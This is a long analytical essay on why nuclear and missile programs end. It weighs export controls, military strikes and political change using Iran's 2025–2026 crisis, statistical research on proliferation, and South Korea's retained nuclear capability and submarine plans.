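On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the complex at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause of the 2015 agreement that would restore the UN sanctions within weeks. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures on 9 September, but the sanctions returned later that month. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the three governments acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with Washington, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its uranium. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt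 arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. Iran cancelled the September inspection arrangement in November.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The heaviest fighting wound down in April, though American strikes continued into the summer. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, a step that had led to sanctions in 2006. Russia and China voted against, and because both hold vetoes on the Council, new action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

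By mid-November neither side had changed its position. The IAEA could not verify the location of the 440.9 kg or of another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Since the second attack, inspectors had visited only the power station at Bushehr. They had never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 war, and did not know exactly where it was. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* quotes Iran's condition for resuming inspections, that "the root causes of the present situation" be addressed first. Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites, but he was relying on outside evidence, and work in a tunnel would be hard to detect.

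### Whether force is delay by another means

Bombing a centrifuge plant, like refusing a sale, makes a government wait longer for a plant it still wants. American intelligence agencies have roughly estimated the delay from bombing, but the effect of the 2015 agreement is better recorded.

| Measure | Effect on the time Iran would need | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 agreement | Material for one bomb: from 2–3 months to about a year | January 2016 to mid-2019 |
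| Strikes of June 2025 | A finished weapon: from 3–6 months to 9–12 | Still the American estimate in May 2026 |
| Strikes from February 2026 | No change in the estimate by May 2026 | |

The figures for the strikes come from Reuters' sources, as relayed in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). They are not directly comparable with the figures for the agreement, because they estimate the time needed to build a weapon, while the agreement's figures cover only the time needed to produce the material for one. Both count from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, and by early 2026 there was no evidence that it had made that decision. Gazeta.ru's *Западные спецслужбы не нашли доказательств создания Ираном ядерного оружия* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Western intelligence agencies had found no enrichment to weapons grade and no steps towards warheads,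 and that the buried uranium seemed untouched.

By these estimates, the June strikes delayed Iran's program by about six months, which is surprisingly little for such extensive damage, probably because the enriched uranium survived. A state that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs only a small plant that it can hide, not one the size of Natanz. In the waiting-time model, if shifts that end a program occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, lengthening the wait from 4.5 to 10.5 months raises the chance of an ending by about 5 percentage points, compared with 24 for the five-year delay in the earlier example.

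An American assessment in July 2026 gave little support to one possible argument for the strikes, that force also changes what a government wants. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that analysts did not expect the continuing strikes to soften Iran's negotiating terms. Khamenei had also forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds, at least in public, and his successors may feel less bound by that ban. His removal had not changed Iran's policy by November, but the new leaders have been in office for less than a year, so it is too early to rule out a change.

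Unlike export controls, strikes can also end inspections. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but now nobody outside Iran can check whether the strikes delayed the program by six months, as they are supposed to have done. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has defined victory as Iran never having a weapon "one way or the other", whether because it lacks the money or the equipment. Outsiders would have to maintain this policy of denial for as long as Iran's government wanted the option of a bomb.

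Military force has had mixed results elsewhere. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein moved to a much larger secret program, which lasted until the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Israel's 2007 attack on a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help seems to have ended that project. Syria had relied on North Korea for the design and had no comparable plant of its own, and four years later it was in a civil war. Iran, by contrast, had been making its own centrifuges for two decades when it was bombed.

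### Whether controls taught these states to supply themselves

Refusals clearly led countries to do some of the work themselves. India finished the Rajasthan reactor after Canada left and built a cryogenic engine after Russia withdrew the technology, and Iran built the conversion plant that China would not sell. Indian officials often credit sanctions with making their space and nuclear engineers self-reliant. If they are right, a control can end its own effect by prompting a country to make the part itself, after which refusing to sell it no longer delays the program.

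But Libya faced many of the same refusals and learned almost nothing, even with Khan as its supplier. Argentina lost its missile suppliers and never made a working guidance system. How well a country learned to supply itself depended on the engineers, factories and steady funding it already had. India had planned for self-sufficiency since the 1950s, well before anyone cut it off, and North Korea had an official doctrine of self-reliance. Judging only by the programs that survived is also misleading, because most of those that failed to supply themselves ended.

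Making the controlled items at home was also slow. Without the controls, India could have used Russian technology to get a cryogenic engine many years sooner, and its power reactors would not have run short of uranium. In these countries, controls on each item seem to have worked for one or two decades and then permanently stopped working.

The controls also created a market. Khan's network sold centrifuges to North Korea and Iran, North Korea sold missiles to Pakistan and Iran, and Iran's engineers later improved what they had bought. These sellers were under controls themselves, so the suppliers' groups had little more to threaten them with. The Congressional Research Service says the exposure of Khan's sales in 2004 made governments reconsider national export laws and ways to stop cargo in transit. By then his three customers, North Korea, Iran and Libya, already had the designs, and only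 Libya handed them over.

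## Whether supply or demand explains why programs end

Political scientists disagree about why a case like Libya's differs from those of Khan's other customers. Some favor a supply-side explanation, in which programs end mainly because states cannot get the technology, material or skill. Others favor a demand-side explanation, in which programs end mainly because governments stop wanting the weapon enough to pay for it. Suppliers can end a program by themselves if the supply-side explanation is right, but otherwise controls help only when a government also has some other reason to stop.

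The statistical research bears on this question only indirectly, because most of it is about which states start nuclear programs or acquire nuclear weapons. Such data record a state the same way whether outsiders kept it from getting a bomb or it chose to stop pursuing one.

### Sensitive help from abroad

Kroenig makes the most direct statistical case for the supply explanation in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). He argues that a state with foreign help can copy a working design, learn from people who have already run a nuclear plant, spend less, and finish before other governments organise against it. In 1958 Israel had little more than a small research reactor. France then built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona and gave it a weapon design, and by 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon.

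Kroenig counts help to a state as sensitive if it assists with designing or building a weapon, supplies a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or assists with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Help with ordinary reactors or missiles does not count. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. He fits a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year.

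| Factor | Change in risk, all countries | Change in risk, 18 countries with weapons programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive nuclear assistance | +711% | +338% |
| Industrial capacity | +2,986% | +2,546% |
| One more point on a 20-point democracy scale | +12% | +12% |

By this measure, a country has industrial capacity if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. There was weaker evidence that a long-standing rival raised the risk and a nuclear-armed ally lowered it.

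An increase of 711% means that recipients of sensitive help were about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 28 times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig reports that the result holds if he removes any one of the three, but loses statistical significance if he removes any two. Nine of the twelve recipients on his list had no nuclear weapon by 2000, including Taiwan, Libya and North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006.

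He comes closest to explaining why programs end when he writes that states which wanted the bomb but could not get substantial help failed to sustain their programs. His main example is Egypt, which the Soviet Union and China both turned down. But he also lists French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980, so Egypt is an imperfect example of a state left without suppliers.

### Reactors, training and competition among sellers

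*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) extends the argument to civilian nuclear help, including help as limited as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Using more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann finds that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats.

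Other researchers have not found the same pattern. Kroenig found that countries that had received help building reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with energy programs were not significantly more likely to succeed. The studies measure different things, since Fuhrmann counts agreements and Miller looks at whether a country operates or is building nuclear power reactors.

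Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that they also attract foreign intelligence and inspectors, and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account well. Their power programs trained nuclear engineers, but also let Washington threaten to withhold a reactor loan and fuel. A supplier that had refused to sell them anything would have had less leverage over them.

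Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that competition among suppliers decides who gets the technology. When many countries are selling, a buyer can play them off against one another for a better price and looser conditions. India did this in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who led its nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, and Indian officials made sure Britain knew about French interest. Great powers can stop such bargaining by organising the sellers into a cartel. Gheorghe's theory is that they manage this best when one power dominates and worst when several are intense rivals.

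She tested the theory by tracing the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. By her count, seven of the ten states that have ever had nuclear weapons acquired them between 1945 and 1974. Two followed between 1975 and 1990, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group began, and one after the Cold War. The pattern matches her prediction, but it covers only three periods, and other things changed over the same years. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970.

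The timing is also a problem. She calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group highly effective from 1975, yet it did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. South Korea gave up its French plant in the same month that the group adopted its guidelines, after the United States had pressed France and Canada separately. Supplier cooperation clearly mattered there, but the group had barely started.

Her Romanian case has a similar difficulty. Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist ruler, wanted to be able to build a weapon at short notice. In 1978, after the cartel had formed, he bought hot cells from a French company, and his scientists used them to separate some plutonium in the mid-1980s. A revolution overthrew him in late 1989, and soon afterwards Romania decided to limit itself to civilian work. Gheorghe attributes the program's end to the tighter market of the 1990s, when Romania could no longer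 buy what it needed. That may explain why the program stayed closed, but Ceaușescu's fall seems a better explanation of why it closed, since the suppliers tightened their rules only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Gheorghe says she does not try to explain why governments want nuclear weapons, and assumes that security is the main reason. Her theory can therefore predict what a determined buyer will be able to get, but not when a buyer will lose interest.

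### Reasons for wanting a weapon, and for losing interest

Most research on demand starts from *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996), which proposes three models. In the security model, states build weapons to deter a threatening rival. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves particular groups, such as nuclear laboratories, whether or not it makes the country safer. In the norms model, the decision depends on whether other countries associate the bomb with prestige or disgrace. Sagan concludes that all three operate, to different degrees in different countries.

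Each model implies a way for a program to end. The threat could ease, or an ally could promise protection. The groups that wanted the weapon could lose power. Or a government could decide that respectable countries do not have such weapons.

Etel Solingen, another political scientist, has made a more specific argument in works published since 1994. In Kroenig's summary, governments that depend on exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because the bomb would put both at risk. Inward-looking and nationalist coalitions have less trade to lose and more to gain from defying foreigners. A country's policy should therefore change when its ruling coalition changes, even if its enemies stay the same. Argentina fits this pattern closely. Britain still held the Falklands in 1991, but Argentina's government had decided that it needed support from Washington and the World Bank.

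Kroenig tested this idea using each country's trade as a share of its economy, and changes in that share over three, five and ten years. Countries with more open economies were neither more nor less likely to acquire the bomb, though in one of his models, countries whose economies were opening up were slightly more likely to. He takes this as evidence against Solingen, but it is a weak test of why programs end. Trade share does not show who governs or what they plan for the economy, and Cavallo could win his argument with the Air Force long before Argentina's trade figures changed. The test also concerns only acquisition, so Solingen's theory could still explain why countries give up weapons even if it is wrong about which ones build them.

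The modern statistical work began with Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), which treated exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons as separate stages. This is useful because a factor can matter at one stage and not at another. For instance, a military threat might push a government to begin, while industry determines whether it finishes. According to Kroenig, Singh and Way found a greater risk of proliferation both in more industrialised countries and in those with threatening rivals, so their results did not favour either supply or demand.

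The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, later used their classification of countries to check its own forecasting models. It found that models with social factors predicted better than models with technical factors alone, though it acknowledged that its models were not perfectly calibrated. This supports the demand side only modestly, because few supply-side scholars would claim that technical capacity is enough to predict a country's behaviour.

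### Kemp's case that centrifuges are now within reach

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, accepts that technology once limited the spread of nuclear weapons but argues that it no longer does. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By the 1960s, according to a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, a fifth of the lower price Tenet recalled for Libya's unfinished plant.

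Kemp studied the history of about twenty centrifuge programs and once-secret American and British government studies of the technology. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Jenkins reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal resources. Kemp argues that a basic centrifuge needs no material that export controls could realistically cover. The design has stayed the same for half a century while ordinary manufacturing has improved, so he expects export refusals to matter less each year. A small plant is also very hard to detect from outside.

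Kemp's list of independent developers includes Italy and Sweden. Both had advanced engineering industries, so their success is weaker evidence about countries like Libya. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same, but he is partly extrapolating from richer countries.

Wood, Glaser and Kemp point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) that Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea did not develop centrifuges from scratch. Even with foreign designs, Iran took far longer than Pakistan to begin enriching uranium, and Libya never did. Khan found customers, which suggests that building a centrifuge independently was much harder than buying one.

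As Jenkins explains, Kemp accepts that controls force a country to do its own development and troubleshooting, and that they can keep it from building the most efficient machines. He objects to relying on them as a permanent barrier, so his evidence undermines controls as a means of denial more than as a means of delay.

South Korea and Taiwan are a harder test of Kemp's argument. Both lost their reprocessing plants in the 1970s, when by his account the technical barrier was already disappearing. Pakistan turned to centrifuges around the same time, but neither South Korea nor Taiwan is known to have built a substantial centrifuge program. Their governments may have thought the work was harder than it was, but more probably they expected the United States to react the same way whichever route they chose. That is consistent with Kemp's own explanation that most capable countries have not built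 weapons because they value their economic and security ties with the United States and its partners more than a bomb.

### Programs that fail through disorganisation

Many governments wanted the bomb and could buy much of what they needed, but could not manage the work. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who interfere with their scientists, or choose managers for loyalty, destroy the professional habits such a project depends on. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer explains the failures of Iraq and Libya largely by weak state institutions, which left leaders unable to plan or supervise their scientists' work.

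Iraq struggled to settle on a method for enriching uranium. According to Kroenig, between 1981 and 1991 it tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before choosing to separate the isotopes with magnets. Libya's idle conversion plant and the squabbling in South Korea's nuclear team fit the same pattern.

This work challenges both Kroenig and Kemp. Libya received every kind of help that Kroenig considers sensitive except weapons-grade material, yet its program barely got started. Kemp says that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge, but this is true only if nearly all states can run a research program. He told MIT News that internal institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, but he expected this in only a small subset of future cases. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer give reasons to think such institutional problems are more common.

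Poor management also makes controls more effective, as Kemp acknowledges. But poor management explains why a program is slow much better than why a government ends it. Libya's effort went badly for more than thirty years, yet Gaddafi kept funding it.

### Why the two sides are hard to separate

The cost of a weapon affects how much a government wants it. Suppose a government continues a program only while it values the finished weapon at more than the remaining cost, and the work costs 10 units a year. With five years left, the remaining cost is 50, and a government that values the weapon at 100 continues. If controls stretch the remaining work to eight years, the cost rises to 80, and the government still continues. A new government that values the weapon at only 70 would also continue at the original cost of 50. But if both changes happen, the cost of 80 exceeds the value of 70 and the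 program ends. Neither change would have ended the program alone, so the ending can't be attributed to just one of them.

Kroenig models supply and demand as separate influences that add together. Fuhrmann finds that civilian help matters more under military threat, which suggests that the two interact, as they do in this example.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study of why states share civilian technology, Fuhrmann finds that they favour allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. A country with a dangerous enemy is more likely to get help and more likely to want a bomb, so some of the apparent effect of help may be due to the enemy. China helped Pakistan partly because both were rivals of India. Refusals can bias the results the other way, because when suppliers cut off governments they suspect of wanting a bomb, some of the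 most determined governments fall in the group that received no help.

Kroenig tried to deal with this by comparing recipients with countries that had similar wealth, industry, rivals and alliances but had received no help. The estimated effect rose to more than 1,200%. But matching can correct only for measured differences, and nobody has a good measure of how badly a government wants the bomb.

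Governments that never start a program create a further selection effect. If a leader considers a weapon but drops the idea because suppliers would probably refuse or allies would find out, researchers have no program to count. Only the more determined or reckless governments enter the data, so controls look weaker than they are. Kemp's sample has the same limitation, because every country in it went ahead with centrifuges. But most countries that never started were probably never tempted, so controls should not get credit for all of them.

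The same ambiguity affects Gheorghe's count of states seeking nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly. She finds that twelve states were seeking or already had such an ability in the late 1970s, but by 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still seeking it. Her argument that sellers became harder to exploit would explain the decline, but a fall in demand after the Cold War would explain it equally well. Kroenig's finding that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to acquire weapons is also hard to interpret, because governments that didn't want the bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

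### What the theories predict about the five abandoned programs

All of these theories concern nuclear weapons, so they apply to Argentina's and South Africa's missiles only by analogy.

| Theory | Where it does best | Where it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig: sensitive help | South Korea, which he lists as having received none | Libya, which received a great deal |
| Gheorghe: control of sellers | South Korea and Taiwan, which lost their reprocessing plants | Libya, which found a seller outside the cartel and still gave up |
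| Sagan: security | South Africa, after Cuban troops left Angola | Taiwan, which still faced China |
| Sagan: domestic politics | Argentina, where Menem overruled the Air Force | South Korea in 1976, when Park remained in power |
| Sagan: norms | Argentina and South Africa, which wanted to join the MTCR | Taiwan, which repeatedly broke its promises |
| Solingen: open economies | Argentina, and Libya in part | South Korea and Taiwan, which sought the bomb while growing rich on exports |
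| Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer: disorganisation | Libya | South Africa, which flew its rocket |

Even some of the cases that fit better are doubtful. Argentina and South Africa may have wanted to join the MTCR because they had come to share its aims, or because membership brought American technology and better relations with Washington. The norms model fits only if they shared the aims, and Botha's question about what South Africa would get in return suggests that the benefits mattered more. Similarly, American protection could have ended South Korea's program by making the country feel safer or by giving the United States something it could threaten to withdraw.

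Supply-side theories are much better at explaining how far the programs got than why governments stopped them. Argentina, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya all still lacked something essential that they had tried to buy abroad. Outsiders had refused or obstructed some of these purchases, though this caused only part of the delay. Losing suppliers was not enough to end a program, since Iraq and Pakistan lost the same suppliers as Argentina and South Korea and kept going. It was not always necessary either, since South Africa could already make its own large motors when it gave them up.

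Demand explains these decisions better than supply does, but partly because its supporters already know which programs ended when they look for a change of mind. Desai took office in India, Rouhani took office in Iran and Pakistan returned to civilian rule, yet all three programs survived. If any of them had ended, the change of government would now look like the obvious cause. A demand-side theory needs to predict which kinds of political change will end a program and which will only interrupt it, and none of these theories does that reliably.

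## What capability remained after programs ended, and whether the decisions could be reversed

A government that gives up a weapon can hand over material, machines and documents and demolish buildings, but its engineers keep what they have learned, and the country keeps the machine shops and universities that supported them. How quickly it could resume depends on both what it gave up and what it kept, and these differed greatly across the five cases. South Korea gets the most space here because it has kept the most capability, and because a majority of its people now tell pollsters they want nuclear weapons.

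Experts disagree about how long technical skill lasts after a program ends. Kang, Suzuki and Hayes (2004), in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, write that a country that has gained technical capacity does not easily lose it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued nearly the opposite in a 1995 article based partly on interviews with American weapon designers. They argued that much of a designer's skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and never fully write it down, so it fades when designers retire and nobody replaces them. Both views can be right about different skills. A civilian nuclear or space industry keeps people practiced in reactor chemistry and rocket engineering, but not in building warheads.

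### Measuring latency

Older indexes of latency added up indicators such as steel output, uranium deposits and numbers of nuclear engineers. Between 34 and 69 countries qualified as latent, depending on the method. One index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of them could make bomb material.

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted enrichment and reprocessing plants instead, because making fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. They checked all 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants, built between 1939 and 2012, in 31 countries. Only ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

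In their main analysis, a country without nuclear weapons counts as latent in any year when it has at least one such plant running, whatever its size. This rule is generous because about 40% of the plants were laboratories, and some could separate only tiny amounts of plutonium. The dataset records each plant's size, so other researchers can apply a stricter rule.

The count also excludes people, weapon designs and missiles. A country that closes its only plant is no longer counted as latent, even if all its engineers stay. Taiwan's unfinished separation plant of 1987 would not count either, though it was the most dangerous part of the program. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, criticise simple indexes for treating every indicator as equally informative, and instead estimate underlying nuclear proficiency with a statistical model that allows for measurement error.

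### Whether latency deters or invites pressure

If latency protects a country, its government has a reason to keep as much of a closed program as it can. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, publicly warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. Fuhrmann uses this example in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* and argues that such threats can work but face serious obstacles. Deterrence works only if the other side believes it will escape punishment by holding back, so a latent state must convince its rivals that it will not build the bomb if they hold back.

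The statistical evidence conflicts. Fuhrmann and Tkach studied pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000 and found that a latent country was nearly 40% less likely to become the target of a military dispute, with other measured factors held at their averages, though they called this finding preliminary. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, examined a wider range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". *Atomic Ambiguity* raises the possibility that doubt about a latent country's intentions leads the United States to seek cooperation with it.

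Countries with these plants are often rich and have powerful allies, so the plants may not be what kept them safe. The cases covered here offer much more evidence that such plants bring pressure than that they deter attack. The United States threatened South Korea and Taiwan over plants they had not yet built, and Iran's enrichment program did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing it.

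### What each country gave up and kept

| Program | Destroyed or sent away | Still in the country | Missing for a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, nuclear | Centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride, weapon documents | Uranium ore concentrate, a few trained staff | Almost everything |
| Taiwan, nuclear | Separation plant, heavy water, most research reactor fuel | Engineers, used fuel from power reactors | A separation plant, and a reactor suited to weapons plutonium |
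| South Africa, nuclear | Six bombs | Highly enriched uranium | Weapon components and a current design team |
| South Africa, missiles | Motor casting pits, test stands, propellant | Overberg test range, one RSA-3 | A production line for large motors |
| Argentina, missile | Motors, airframes, guidance equipment | Falda del Carmen, engineers | Large solid motors and working guidance |
| South Korea, nuclear | No plant to remove | Power reactors, used fuel, engineers | A separation or enrichment plant |

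Libya lost the most and had the least skill to rebuild. Its remaining uranium ore concentrate would need several industrial steps to become bomb material, but Libya has not always guarded it well. In March 2023, IAEA inspectors discovered that ten drums holding about 2.5 tonnes were missing from a store in the south. Forces that controlled the area soon said they had found the drums nearby.

South Africa kept the most dangerous material, its highly enriched uranium. It has never published the size of the stock, but outside estimates in the mid-2010s were around 220 kg. Its bombs had held about 55 kg each, so that would be enough for four more. South Africa has used some of the uranium to make medical isotopes, and the IAEA inspects the rest. The Obama administration tried and failed to persuade the government to give it up. South Africa could therefore skip enrichment if it resumed its nuclear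 program, but its missile engineers would have to rebuild their factories.

Argentina's engineers went back to building rockets. In 1996 a Russian launcher carried a small Argentine satellite into orbit, and most of the 20 engineers who built it came from the Condor program, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. CONAE opened a satellite ground station at Falda del Carmen in 1997 and the next year announced plans for a launcher that would first fly in 2003. A small liquid-fuel test rocket, the Tronador I, flew in 2007 and 2008. CONAE insisted the project had started from scratch, but researchers told the newspaper *Perfil* that it employed Condor veterans, some of whom had returned from the United States to join it.

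The Tronador II was meant to put more than 200 kg into orbit at 400 km. A rocket that can do this could also carry a heavier load well beyond 300 km, so Argentina was openly trying to regain much of the ability it had given up, at the same site and with some of the same people. Milhollin and White had warned of this in 1992. But the project now belonged to a civilian agency in a country that followed MTCR rules, and the Air Force had no requirement for a missile. The Tronador II also missed its planned first flight in 2010, and later test vehicles flew only short distances.

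### South Korea's undeclared experiments

Chun's government dispersed the people who had worked for Park. In 1981 the Agency for Defense Development dismissed a third of its missile staff, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) went almost nine years without the word "atomic" in its name, according to Han. In 1991 South Korea said it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing plants, even for peaceful use, and repeated the pledge in a joint declaration with North Korea that took effect in 1992.

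Some scientists carried on anyway. In April and May 1982, a small group at KAERI separated a tiny amount of plutonium from about 2.5 kg of used research reactor fuel. In January and February 2000, four or five KAERI researchers used lasers to enrich uranium three times, with equipment meant for separating isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Kang and colleagues report that the experiments produced 0.2 g of uranium with an average enrichment of 10%. The IAEA later found that enrichment had peaked at 77%. The sample contained about 0.02 g of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the amount the agency uses as its measure for a first weapon.

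KAERI hid the laser work from its ministry for four years. It admitted the work to the ministry in June 2004 because South Korea had just ratified the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. Traces of uranium in those samples would probably have exposed the experiments. The ministry told the IAEA that August. The plutonium work had stayed secret for longer, although American intelligence officials had heard rumours since the early 1980s. IAEA samples from a former KAERI site in 1997 and 2003 contained traces of plutonium, and the agency discussed the experiment with the ministry in December 2003.

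In November 2004 the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. Kang and colleagues, writing before that decision, thought the laser work had no support from senior policymakers, which seems right given the amounts involved and how the scientists concealed it. The experiments are better evidence that skill and curiosity survived than that the government wanted a bomb. They also show that inspectors could miss laboratory work for two decades, though a plant large enough to supply a weapon would be much harder to hide.

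### The missile limits

South Korea's missile program restarted much sooner. In September 1978 the country successfully tested the Baekgom, the missile based on the Nike Hercules. The Carter administration then negotiated a 180 km limit on the range of South Korean missiles, which Seoul accepted in 1979. Chun shut the missile work down, but ordered a new missile after North Korean agents tried to kill him in Rangoon in October 1983. The missile half of Park's program therefore doesn't meet the ten-year test for abandonment, though the nuclear half does.

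The two governments then raised the limit to 300 km around the time South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, and to 800 km in 2012. They removed the limit on warhead weight in 2017, and in May 2021 President Joe Biden and President Moon Jae-in ended the remaining restrictions. That September South Korea tested a ballistic missile from a submarine. If South Korea ever built a nuclear warhead, it would already have missiles that could carry one, which Park's government never had.

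The United States relaxed the limits mainly because North Korea's missiles and nuclear weapons had made South Korean missiles seem useful. It had prevented the capability for decades and then allowed it when the threat changed, much as the suppliers did with India.

### What South Koreans tell pollsters

The East Asia Institute, a Seoul research organisation, has regularly asked whether South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat persists. Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) reports the results.

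| Year | In favour |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6% |
| 2023 | 58.5% |
| 2024 | 71.4% |
| 2025 | 67.5% |
| 2026 | 69.1% |

The dip in 2023 followed the Washington Declaration, in which the United States promised to consult South Korea more closely about using American nuclear weapons to defend it. This is only one change in a short series, but it is consistent with the idea that reassurance reduces demand for a bomb.

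A Gallup Korea poll in August 2026 found 65% of South Koreans in favour of nuclear armament and 30% against. Among those who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war, 58% still wanted nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026), so some people evidently want them for other reasons, perhaps status or independence from Washington. The response rate was only 9.5%. Neither poll's question, as reported, mentioned sanctions or harm to the alliance, and respondents can say yes without facing the consequences that Park's government faced in 1975.

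### Submarines, enrichment and reprocessing

South Korea still needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel covered by the two countries' civil nuclear cooperation agreement. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work with it on the project's requirements, "including avenues to source fuel". It also supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing, subject to the agreement and American law.

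This is a large change from 1975, when American officials objected to the mere presence of a reprocessing plant, but South Korea has gained little from it so far. Talks opened in Seoul in June 2026. A second round was planned for July but had not taken place by early November, when South Korea approved its acquisition strategy for the submarines (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project* describes both). The government wants to start the project in 2027, launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and deploy it later that decade.

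Seoul hopes to get the fuel through a separate military agreement, as Australia did, so it doesn't have to revise the civilian one first. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections could make this harder. In January, four Democratic senators had warned President Trump that the plan could undermine nonproliferation policy. Public enthusiasm for a bomb may also make the fuel harder to get. Eliot Kang, a former American nonproliferation official, cautioned that talk of nuclear weapons could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

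The IAEA's first report on the submarines, released in November 2026, describes reactors designed and built in South Korea. South Korea would make their fuel from imported uranium, enriched to no more than 20%, but the report does not name a supplier. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* adds that the agency has concluded every year since 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

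Submarine fuel needs its own inspection arrangement because normal inspections cannot continue while a submarine is at sea. Article 14 of South Korea's inspection agreement allows a temporary exemption for military uses other than weapons, but no country has yet concluded such an arrangement. South Korea and the IAEA held their first technical talks on 8 October. At the agency's board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador said that all member states should agree on the terms, not just the IAEA and Seoul. The United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

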